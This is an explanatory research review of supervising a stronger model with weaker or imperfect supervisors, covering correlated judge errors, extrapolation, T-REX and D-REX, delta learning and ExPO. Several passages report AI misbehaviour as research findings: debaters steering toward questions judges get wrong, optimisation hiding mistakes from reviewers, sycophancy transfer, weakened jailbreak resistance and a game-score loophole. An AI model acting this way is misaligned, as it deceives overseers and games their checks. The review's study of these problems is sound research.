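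Recent evidence on this is discouraging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs with known answers, six frontier models averaged 89% accuracy and five small open-weight models (whose parameters are public) averaged 66%. The correlation between frontier and small models' errors averaged only 0.07. At those accuracies, a small model is wrong on roughly 43% of the pairs a frontier model gets wrong, compared with 34% of all pairs. Because the small model is right on most of the frontier model's mistakes, giving it a negative weight would reinforce those mistakes.

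Two models from the same family might match better, but among the open-weight judges, errors correlated less within a family than across families on one dataset and more on another.

For human judges, thinking time is an obvious axis to extrapolate along, but its effect may not continue in a straight line. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses experiments in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule, and followed the rule's wording more closely when they were forced to wait before answering. Earlier research suggests that the delay only lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. If so, more time should have no further effect. Extrapolating from hurried to delayed judgements with an overshoot of 1 would still double the shift, so the student would imitate a judge more literal than any person would be, however long they waited.

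Tools can also make judgements worse. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers questions on law, surgery and translation, along with GPT-4's answers, and let them look things up online. Online research made the participants more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment, people who talked with an older model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

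Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of assistance and say that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones. Still, if the better supervisor is a person with an AI assistant and the worse one is the same person without it, part of the difference between them may be deference to the assistant, which extrapolation would exaggerate.

Deliberate degradation makes the order certain, since nobody doubts which of the two supervisors is worse. The easy version is to copy a supervisor's labels and flip some at random, but this turns out to be useless against systematic mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on a fraction p of some group of questions, and the copy has a fraction f of its labels flipped. The copy is right on p + f(1 - 2p) of the group. With an overshoot of α, the weighted share of right labels is

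p + αf(2p - 1)

The share rises if p is above one half and falls if p is below one half. The majority answer in the group therefore never changes, so a student that learns it gains nothing. Degradation is useful only if it makes the supervisor's own systematic mistakes more frequent. Hiding part of each question might do this, but confirming it requires correct answers.

### What agreement can measure

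When supervisors make mistakes independently, their answers alone are enough to recover their error rates. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as -1. The average product of two supervisors' labels is then (1 - 2ρ_1)(1 - 2ρ_2). For supervisors with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the three pairs give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two averages that involve the best supervisor and dividing by the third gives

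(1 - 2ρ_1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so ρ_1 is 10%, provided that the supervisor is better than chance. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 extends this idea to more kinds of answers and mistakes.

If all three supervisors shared a misconception, these averages would not change. If the misconception applied to 10% of questions, the method would rank the supervisors correctly but still estimate their error rates at 10%, 20% and 30%, when the true rates would be 18%, 26% and 34%.

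Mistakes shared by only some of the supervisors can reverse their estimated ranking. Suppose one supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, and the other two are wrong 20% of the time on exactly the same questions. The averages are 0.48, 0.48 and 1. The method then estimates an error rate of 26% for the best supervisor and zero for the other two, so weights based on these estimates would push the student away from the best supervisor.

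Language models share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k - 1)φ)

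which comes to 2.2 for the nine models. Kohli's figures for human annotators on the same kinds of questions are higher, between 4.0 and 5.8. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, similarly warn that shared weights, data and training methods may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. No weights that sum to one can correct these 29 labels, because any weighted combination of nine identical answers is the same answer. Even with access to the correct answers, Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

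Using better models doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, three frontier judges from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above they were worth 1.4 independent votes. The average correlation can also be misleading, because when a small group of judges fails together, it can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

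Li and Cai prove the general point with a short argument. Add any amount to the truth on each question and subtract it from every supervisor's error. All the answers stay the same, so no analysis of them can detect the change. Disagreements reveal only how each supervisor's error differs from the average error. The average error itself matters for more than the level of accuracy, because it also changes the best weights. For answers of 13 and 15:

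| Truth | Average error | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 and -1.5 |
| 11 | 3 | 2 and -1 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

### What clean labels add

With a small set of clean labels, there is no need to assume that mistakes are independent. The set must be larger when the supervisors' error rates are closer together. Suppose two supervisors make independent mistakes at rates of 10% and 30%, and both label the same clean questions. About 30 questions are enough to make the expected difference between their error rates twice its standard error. At rates of 10% and 12%, it takes about 2,000. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a trusted set to measure each judge's accuracy and to find the mistakes that judges share.

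A small set of clean labels can also miss rare types of question. If a type makes up 1% of all questions, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen clean labels include none of it, and an error the supervisors share only on that type would then go unnoticed. Clean labels tend to be available for questions that are easy to check, where the supervisors may share fewer mistakes than elsewhere.

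Even perfect knowledge of each supervisor's accuracy is not enough to choose the weights. A student that fits its labels by least squares on fixed features inherits only the errors that its features can express. With weights w_1 and w_2, Li and Cai give its exact squared error as

error with correct labels + average of (w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2)²

where a_1 and a_2 are the inherited parts of the two supervisors' errors. The remaining parts still count against a supervisor's accuracy.

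Suppose one supervisor's error has one unit that the student can learn and one unrelated unit that it cannot, for a squared error of 2. A second supervisor's error is two units that the student cannot learn, for a squared error of 4. A student trained on the second supervisor does as well as one trained on correct labels, even though that supervisor is less accurate. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

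A supervisor's error can even help a student that doesn't simply fit its labels by least squares. Suppose regularisation shrinks a student's outputs to half the value of its labels. If the true value is 1, correct labels lead the student to output 0.5, while a supervisor's wrong label of 2 leads it to output 1.

### Identical data, opposite weights

To show what the supervisors' answers leave open, Li and Cai construct two worlds in which all the unlabelled data are identical. Let u, z and v be independent features that equal 1 or -1 with equal probability. The supervisors' answers are

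supervisor 1 = 2u + z + v

supervisor 2 = -2u + z - v

In the first world the truth is u/2 + v, and in the second it is -(u/2 + v). The student can use u and z but not v. If supervisor 1 has weight t, the student learns (4t - 2)u + z. The best weight makes the coefficient of u equal to 1/2 in the first world and -1/2 in the second.

| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is -(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
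| Squared error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Best weights | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Squared error of the best student | 2 | 2 |

Without clean labels, any method of choosing weights has an expected error at least 0.25 above the best possible in at least one of the worlds. Equal weights achieve this limit, so no amount of unlabelled data can improve on them in the worst case. The feature z is a shared error because both supervisors include it and the truth does not. It accounts for half of the best student's error, and no affine weights can remove it.

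The best weights there are ordinary mixtures, but in a second construction the best weights extrapolate. Each of two supervisors has a squared error of 5 in both worlds. In one world, the best weights are 2.5 and -1.5, which reduce the student's error to 3.33, compared with 4.83 for the best mixture. In the other world, the best weights are swapped, and using 2.5 and -1.5 would give an error of 14. Knowing each supervisor's exact accuracy doesn't help, because the accuracies are the same in both worlds.

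This also qualifies the earlier conclusion that equally accurate supervisors provide no direction for extrapolation. The conclusion holds for random label flips, but equally accurate supervisors can still differ in how much of their error a particular student inherits.

### How many clean labels the weights require

The clean labels only have to settle the choice between candidate students, which takes far fewer of them than training a student from scratch. In a linear setting with normally distributed data, where a student with correct labels could learn the truth, Li and Cai calculate the expected extra error from choosing affine weights with n clean labels:

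k(σ² + R) / (n - k - 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the clean labels, R is the squared error that remains with the best weights, and k is the number of independent differences between the candidate students, usually 1 for two supervisors and 9 for ten. If σ² and R are both 1, keeping the extra error to 0.05 takes 42 clean labels for two supervisors and 370 for ten. The formula doesn't include the number of features the student uses.

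Extra assumptions can reduce the number of clean labels needed. With at least three supervisors, assuming a suitable form of independence leaves only one unknown number, however many supervisors there are. That number can't be estimated from the supervisors' answers alone, but it can be estimated from a few clean labels. Someone with plenty of clean labels may do better by training on them directly.

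These calculations assume squared loss and one linear learner shared by every supervisor. Training a new output layer on a frozen network meets the linearity assumption, but ordinary finetuning of a whole language model does not. Adjusting the training settings separately for each set of labels also means the learner is no longer shared. The experiments use synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open whether the results extend to other losses. The counts of clean labels are therefore only a rough guide for language models. However, the argument that shared errors are invisible applies to any kind of student, because it concerns what the data contain.

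### When the strongest teacher is not the best one

In experiments on language models, too, accuracy was an unreliable guide to a supervisor's value. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had nine teacher models write solutions to mathematics problems and trained students of three sizes on those solutions. They kept only the problems that all nine teachers had answered correctly, which left 4,951 of the 7,500 in one dataset. Every student therefore saw the same questions with correct final answers, but more accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students.

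Hu and colleagues then chose among correct solutions from 30 models by estimating how much the student would have to change to learn each one. The estimate combines how improbable the text is under the student with how the student represents it internally. For each problem, they picked at random from the fifth of the solutions with the lowest estimates, trained the student and then recalculated the estimates. A student with three billion parameters averaged 52.4 over six tasks, compared with 49.1 for the next-best selection method.

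The cause here differs from the one in Li and Cai's theory, since the final answers contained no errors. Written solutions also vary in style, length and the steps they spell out, and a student learns all of these. The difference between a stronger and a weaker teacher's solutions therefore mixes accuracy with other qualities, and extrapolation would exaggerate all of them. Supervisors who give only a label or a score avoid this problem. The largest student in these experiments had eight billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger students depend as much on a good match.

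### The idealised human judge

If every supervisor is a person, the quality axis runs from hurried, poorly informed judgement to careful, well-informed judgement. Its far end is an idealised human judge with all the time, expertise and help that could make a difference. This judge has no reducible error, but still makes the mistakes that people make under the best conditions. In the example with answers of 13 and 15, the idealised judge answers 11.

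Such mistakes could be serious in the areas where people most want help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They add that optimisation tends to concentrate an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers how to tolerate such mistakes instead of cancelling them. In a debate before a human judge, one AI system argues for a claim and another argues against it. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The opposing system is therefore allowed to overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. With debaters of unlimited ability, the claim wins only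 if some argument for it would survive any such set of errors.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide partial evidence. But comparing a judge with such a team detects only the mistakes the team avoids. If the team corrects the judge on 12% of questions and makes the same mistake on another 5%, the measured error rate is 12% and the true rate is 17%.

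The fraction also depends on which questions the judge sees. Irving points out that trained debaters might steer toward unusual questions on which people are often wrong, even if they are reliable on the questions they normally see. Error rates measured for extrapolation could also change if the student later faces questions unlike those used to choose the weights.

Changing the task can reduce errors that better judges would still make. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably, for instance with an AI assistant or a debate. In one of its examples, a judge cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. Running the program would show this without anyone's judgement, and the result could serve as a clean label.

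## Training on the difference between a better and a worse supervisor

Affine weights sum to one, so they combine the supervisors' answers into another answer for the student to copy. A simpler method raises the probability of the better supervisor's output and lowers that of the worse one's. The weights are then 1 and -1, which sum to zero. In the earlier example, the truth is 10 and two supervisors with a shared error of 1 answer 13 and 15. The difference is 13 - 15 = -2. The truth and the shared error both cancel out, so the difference gives the student a direction (downwards) but no target value. The result therefore depends on where the student starts and when training stops.

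A student that starts as a copy of the better supervisor and moves by α times the difference ends at 13 - 2α, just as it would with an overshoot of α. But most students start somewhere else. With α = 1, a student that answers 12 moves to 10, which is correct, and one that answers 9 moves to 7. The supervisors' shared error does no harm here, but the student's own error affects the result. Even a student that is better than both supervisors can learn from them if the difference points in the direction that corrects its own error.

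### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Researchers tried this on video games and simulated robots several years before they tried it on language models. In that work, the supervisor is a demonstrator who plays a game, and the student is an agent that learns from watching. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program infers a reward for each situation from the demonstrations, then trains the agent to collect as much reward as possible. The program usually picks a reward that makes the demonstrator's play nearly optimal, so the agent ends up about as good as the demonstrator.

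Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, looked instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. They call the method T-REX, though it has no connection with V-REx. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of play. If S_b and S_w are the total rewards of a better and a worse demonstration, the loss for that pair is

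-log [exp(S_b) / (exp(S_b) + exp(S_w))]

This depends only on the difference S_b - S_w. An agent then trains on the learned reward, and nothing limits its performance to that of the best demonstration.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues ranked twelve demonstrations from a partly trained agent by their true scores. The student beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In the eighth game, Hero, the student scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. The learned reward was also wrong in Pong, where it was higher for long games without a clear winner.

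Supervisors don't normally come with true scores, so the method's tolerance for ranking errors matters. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When crowd workers compared the Atari demonstrations, they ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the student still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On most of the robot tasks, ranking the demonstrations by how long the demonstrator had been training was enough. If a learner improves over time, its demonstrations can therefore be ranked by quality without anyone judging them.

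### Making the ranking with noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that does not need a ranking of the original demonstrations. D-REX first trains a copy of the demonstrator. The copy then plays many games in which it sometimes takes a random action instead of its own choice. D-REX ranks games with fewer random actions above games with more, and uses T-REX to learn a reward from that ranking.

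| Game | Best demonstration, T-REX | Student, T-REX | Best demonstration, D-REX | Student, D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | -6 | -2 | 14 | -10 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

The D-REX student also beat the best demonstration on both robot tasks, by 77% and 418%. These results slightly overstate how well both methods perform, because each score comes from the best of three training runs, and picking that run requires knowing the true score. The very high D-REX score on Q*bert comes from a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. Without Q*bert, the average gain over the best demonstration on Atari was 39%.

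Adding noise probably works here, even though flipping a supervisor's labels at random created no useful direction, because random actions in a game have consequences. The robot falls over or the player crashes, and the reward network can learn that these events are more common with more noise. A randomly flipped label has no such visible consequences. Adding noise to a supervisor should therefore work for tasks in which mistakes visibly spoil later steps, such as long pieces of reasoning or code, but not for isolated yes-or-no labels.

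The D-REX paper also proves a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator:

best possible score - demonstrator's score > f + 2e/(1 - γ)

Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, and f measures how far the situations the student reaches differ from those the best possible player would reach. The discount factor γ, which is below one, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, 2/(1 - γ) is 200. Suppose the best possible score is 100, the demonstrator scores 60 and f is zero. The student is then certain to outscore the demonstrator if the learned reward's error is always below 0.2. This guarantee requires a more accurate learned reward when the demonstrator is better. If the demonstrator scores 95, the error must stay below 0.025.

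Rankings help reduce e because each comparison rules out some possible rewards. If rewards are weighted sums of known features and each comparison cut the remaining set at random, about seven comparisons would rule out 99% of the possibilities. Real comparisons overlap more than random ones, so in practice it takes many more.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model can improve by learning to prefer one response to another, even if the preferred response is no better than what the model already writes. The difference in quality, which they call the delta, is enough. They count a pair of responses as demonstrating this only if ordinary finetuning on the preferred response fails to help and training on the preference takes the model beyond that response's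 quality.

A pilot study met both requirements. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters, and all the responses came from weaker models. Finetuning on the better response in each pair lowered the student's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training on the preferences instead raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

Most of the experiments used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common way to train on preferences. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training. For each response, it computes the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the frozen copy's, and divides this by the response's length. The margin is this quantity for the better response minus the same quantity for the worse one, multiplied by a constant that the user chooses. The loss is

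-log [1 / (1 + exp(-margin))]

The gradient of this loss pushes the two responses in opposite directions, with weights 1 and -1, but multiplies both weights by 1/(1 + exp(margin)). That factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, so a pair has less effect on training once the student has learned it. The loss also cannot fall below zero. A fixed negative weight on log loss has neither property.

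### A condition for improvement

To explain why weak pairs can help a strong student, Geng and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions. They drop the frozen copy and use the plain loss

-(log p(better supervisor's label) + (-1) × log p(worse supervisor's label))

When the supervisors agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing from the question. All the information comes from their disagreements.

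Each model in this setting is an arrow, and each question is a random point. The model answers "yes" when the point lies on the arrow's side. The truth is an arrow too, and a model that points 45° away from it is wrong on 45/180, or a quarter, of the questions. On average, training moves the student's arrow by a multiple of the better supervisor's arrow minus the worse one's, with both scaled to length one. The student begins to improve if

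(c_b - c_w)(1 - c_s²) - c_s × n > 0

where c_b, c_w and c_s are the cosines of the angles between the truth and the better supervisor, the worse supervisor and the student.

The factor c_b - c_w measures how much better one supervisor is than the other, and is always positive. The factor 1 - c_s² is the student's room for improvement, which shrinks to zero as the student approaches the truth. The number n measures whether the supervisors' difference would add to the student's existing errors. It is computed from the part of each arrow at right angles to the truth, by subtracting the worse supervisor's part from the better one's and taking the dot product of the result with the student's part. If the student's errors resemble the better supervisor's more than the worse one's, n is positive and counts against improvement.

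In two dimensions, supervisors with the same accuracies can lead to very different results. Suppose the student points 30° to the left of the truth and is right 83.3% of the time. The better supervisor is 60° off and right 66.7% of the time, and the worse one is 90° off and right half the time. The table shows the student's accuracy after it moves by different multiples of the difference between the two supervisors.

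| Better supervisor | Worse supervisor | Value of the condition | Moved by 0.25 | Moved by 1 | Moved without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° left | 90° left | 0.18 | 86.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 60° right | 90° right | 0.07 | 84.3% | 86.2% | 91.7% |
| 60° right | 90° left | 0.93 | 98.9% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| 60° left | 90° right | -0.68 | 75.4% | 66.7% | 58.3% |

When both supervisors err on the same side, the worse one makes larger versions of the better one's mistakes, and the student improves at every distance shown. When they err on opposite sides and the student errs on the same side as the better one, training strengthens the mistakes the student shares with it. If the student instead errs on the same side as the worse one, it improves very quickly and then goes far past the truth. A positive value guarantees only that the student improves at first, so the theorem also specifies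 how long to train.

If the errors are random, the problem mostly goes away in high dimensions, because two random directions are then almost at right angles and n is close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student that is right 80% of the time and supervisors that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of supervisor pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Their formula gives a threshold of about 1,600. With the same supervisors, the threshold rises to about 480,000 for a student that is right 95% of the time, because there is much less room for improvement and the noise is the same.

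The weak point is the assumption that errors are random. Given the pattern of shared mistakes that Hossain and colleagues found, a strong student with one strong and one weak supervisor would probably share many more mistakes with the strong one. In that case n would be positive, and adding dimensions would not remove it.

### An 8B student with 3B and 1.5B supervisors

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through ordinary finetuning but not preference training. Its developers' recipe for preference training uses responses from models as large as 72B, scored by GPT-4o at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed that the larger model's response is usually better, so they used no judge.

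| Benchmark | 3B supervisor | 1.5B supervisor | Student before | Student after | Student after the original recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 57.5 | 45.8 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.1 | 41.6 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 77.7 | 66.2 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 17.8 | 7.2 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
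| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.2 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.5 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 64.0 | 44.2 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |

On average, the student passed its better supervisor, a 3B model, by 5.9 points and matched the student trained with much stronger supervisors. This is good evidence that training on the difference between weak supervisors can improve a strong student, but weaker evidence that a student can overtake a supervisor that is ahead of it. The student was already ahead of the 3B model on four of the eleven benchmarks. Of the seven where it was behind, it overtook the supervisor on only three (GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2 and, by half a point, TruthfulQA), and it got worse on HumanEval.

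On MATH, the student gained 11.4 points but remained 20.5 points below the 3B supervisor. The original recipe gave the same score of 42.6, so the weak supervisors probably did not cause the gap. Preference training seems able to improve this student only by a limited amount.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family, its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2, and finetuning on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. The student was itself the better supervisor, so any gain counts as surpassing the supervisor, but a gain of 0.4 points is small.

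The result held under other changes. With OLMo-2-7B-SFT as the student, the same two supervisors raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o, which agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, gave 62.9 instead of 63.4. The student gained 2.1 points even when the preferred supervisor was 11.4 points worse than the student.

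### How large the difference should be

To test how the size of the gap between supervisors affects the student's performance, Geng and colleagues trained a student on each of the 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average difference between the two ratings until the difference reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

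The quality of the preferred response mattered much less. Once the better supervisor was about as good as the student, improving it further added little. Training on differences gives roughly the same gain whether the better supervisor is a 3B or a 72B model, so the student can easily pass only the 3B model. To beat a supervisor that is far ahead of the student, it would make more sense to imitate it first and train on differences once imitation stops helping.

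Two of the 21 pairs made the student worse than it was before training. In both, the preferred response came from the 72B model and the rejected one from the 32B or the 14B model. During training, the student's probabilities for both responses fell. This can happen because the loss depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 8% to 1%, their ratio rises from 1.25 to 5, but the student also becomes more likely to write something else. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, since training then discourages good behaviour. Tracking the probability of the preferred response during training would at least reveal the problem.

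### Training follows whatever differs

One experiment replaced quality with something that anyone can count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average when prompts asked for bold sections. Geng and colleagues then trained it on responses with two or three headings:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Finetuning on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
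| Finetuning on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| Preferring 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 to 3 | 1.1 |
| Preferring one response with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The student that learned to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading, although no response in its training data had more than three. Reaching 81.1 headings through an affine combination of two and three headings would take an overshoot of 78. That number resulted from the length of training, the settings and how easily the student could produce more headings, rather than from anyone's choice.

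The experiment supports the hypothesis, because the student went far beyond both supervisors in the direction of their difference. It also shows the danger, since the student would exaggerate any other trait that differs consistently between the supervisors. If the better supervisor gives longer answers slightly more often, the student may learn to write much longer ones.

The main experiment showed possible signs of this. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to trick into answering harmful requests, with an average resistance of 57.6 compared with 71.1. After training on their difference, the student's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model's lower resistance cannot be the whole explanation, because the student's resistance also fell to 82.0 after training on a pair of Llama models in which the preferred one was more resistant, and to 79.1 with the original recipe. Geng and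 colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these runs shared, were partly responsible.

### Later uses and a failed replication

The method was soon used to train a major open model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further finetuning on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, which suggested that it had nothing more to gain from imitation. Its developers paired the same kind of reasoning with much poorer reasoning by Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. Training on these preferences improved the model across a wide range of benchmarks, though it was important to stop early. The finished 32B model, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, narrowed the gap to Qwen3 32B, the better supervisor, but did not close it.

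*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how preference training on the same data at first lowered the accuracy of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each input passes through only some parts of the network. This had not happened with an ordinary network. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the parts, the training improved the model's responses without damaging its reasoning.

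Whether the student learns from the better answers is less certain. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports an experiment on mathematics in which a single 4B model wrote both responses in every pair. An 8B student improved from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whether it learned to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, one correct answer to another, one wrong answer to another, or even wrong answers to correct ones. The last result is hard to explain if the student learns mainly from the correctness of the final answer. Some of the gain must come from other features of the responses or from the training itself, so tests of this method should include a run with reversed pairs.

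Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tried to replicate the result with different students and supervisors and mostly failed. They started with preference data in which GPT-style judges had ranked responses from many models, and replaced those responses with ones from a fixed pair of models. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the original data raised its average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training it on the fixed pairs lowered that score by an average of 0.14 points.

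They attribute this to style. Suppose the better supervisor uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a fraction p_b of its responses, and the worse one in a fraction p_w. Someone who knew only whether each response had the feature could guess the preferred one with an accuracy of

1/2 + |p_b - p_w|/2

With fractions of 90% and 30%, this is 80%, and more data from the same two supervisors doesn't lower it. A feature can also be more common from one supervisor in mathematics and from the other in programming, so it looks harmless on average but still predicts the preferred response in each subject. For one pair of models, a simple classifier that used only formatting could perfectly separate preferred from rejected answers to arithmetic problems.

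Students trained on fixed pairs became much better at ranking the preferred response above the rejected one than students trained on the original data, but they improved less on benchmarks. This is consistent with the students learning to recognise a supervisor's style, but Curci and colleagues did not confirm it by removing the stylistic differences. Instead, they tested it indirectly by drawing responses from nine models and ranking the models by their benchmark scores, without judging individual responses. Three of four students improved more than with fixed pairs. For Gemma2-2B, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The results were still well below those from the original data.

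It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success with a fixed pair. One difference is that their preferred responses were shorter on average, perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. In the data from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs, and Curci and colleagues had discarded responses that reached the limit. Learning to avoid repetition is more useful to a student than learning to write longer responses. But Geng and colleagues also used smaller students in several cases, and pairs of OLMo models with little difference in length did badly too.

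### A trait that no single example shows

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced sycophancy from the supervisors to the student. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Part of its preference data came from the fixed pair of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, and the 32B model switched 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model.

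Training on that part alone gave a rate of 35%. With the preferences reversed, the rate was 0.6%, well below the student's starting rate. Across 15 students with different pairs of supervisors, the logarithm of the ratio between the supervisors' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other preference training methods had at least as strong an effect as DPO, while finetuning on the preferred responses alone had less than half of DPO's effect. The student therefore learned mostly from the difference between its supervisors, as the theory predicts, although nobody had intended to teach it this trait.

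Reading the data would not have revealed this. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of more than one turn, and none showed a model giving in to a mistaken objection. The preferred responses agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible, judging by the model's internal activity, did not lower the rate. The trait seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, in whatever makes one model's writing more probable than the other's.

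Blank and colleagues recommend choosing preferred and rejected responses from models with similar rates of sycophancy, for instance by drawing on a large pool of models. The same precaution applies to any other trait that can be measured in the supervisors beforehand. A varied pool offers some protection against traits that nobody has thought to measure, but not against those that better models tend to have more often, because training on the difference in quality then also favors those traits.

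## Extrapolating from a weaker model through a stronger one

Preference pairs from a better and a worse supervisor set the direction of training but not how far it goes. In one case, training on a preference for three headings over two ended with 81 headings. If the supervisors are models whose parameters or probabilities the user can read, the user can also set the distance by choosing the overshoot α, which gives the stronger model an affine weight of 1 + α and the weaker one a weight of -α. Some students trained this way have surpassed the stronger model.

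### Extrapolating a model's parameters

The earliest of these methods, ExPO, needs no training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, took a model with parameters θ_0 and a version of it with parameters θ_1 that had gone through further training on human preferences. They then computed a new model:

θ_2 = (1 + α)θ_1 - αθ_0

Zheng and colleagues argue that for a small step, the new model's quality is roughly the quality at θ_1 plus α times the slope of quality in the direction from θ_0 to θ_1. The step helps if quality is still rising at θ_1, so the method relies on preference training having stopped short of the best point. They think this is common, partly because such training usually penalises drift from the starting model.

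They tested ExPO on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose α from five values between 0.1 and 0.5, using a separate reward model to score the outputs. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a GPT-4 baseline. The largest gain in win rate was from 36.1% to 46.2%. After a correction for the judge's preference for long responses, the same model's win rate rose only from 24.9% to 27.2%, so longer responses probably explain much of the gain.

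In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave one starting model different amounts of preference data and then extrapolated. These are the corrected win rates:

| Preference data used | Before ExPO | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

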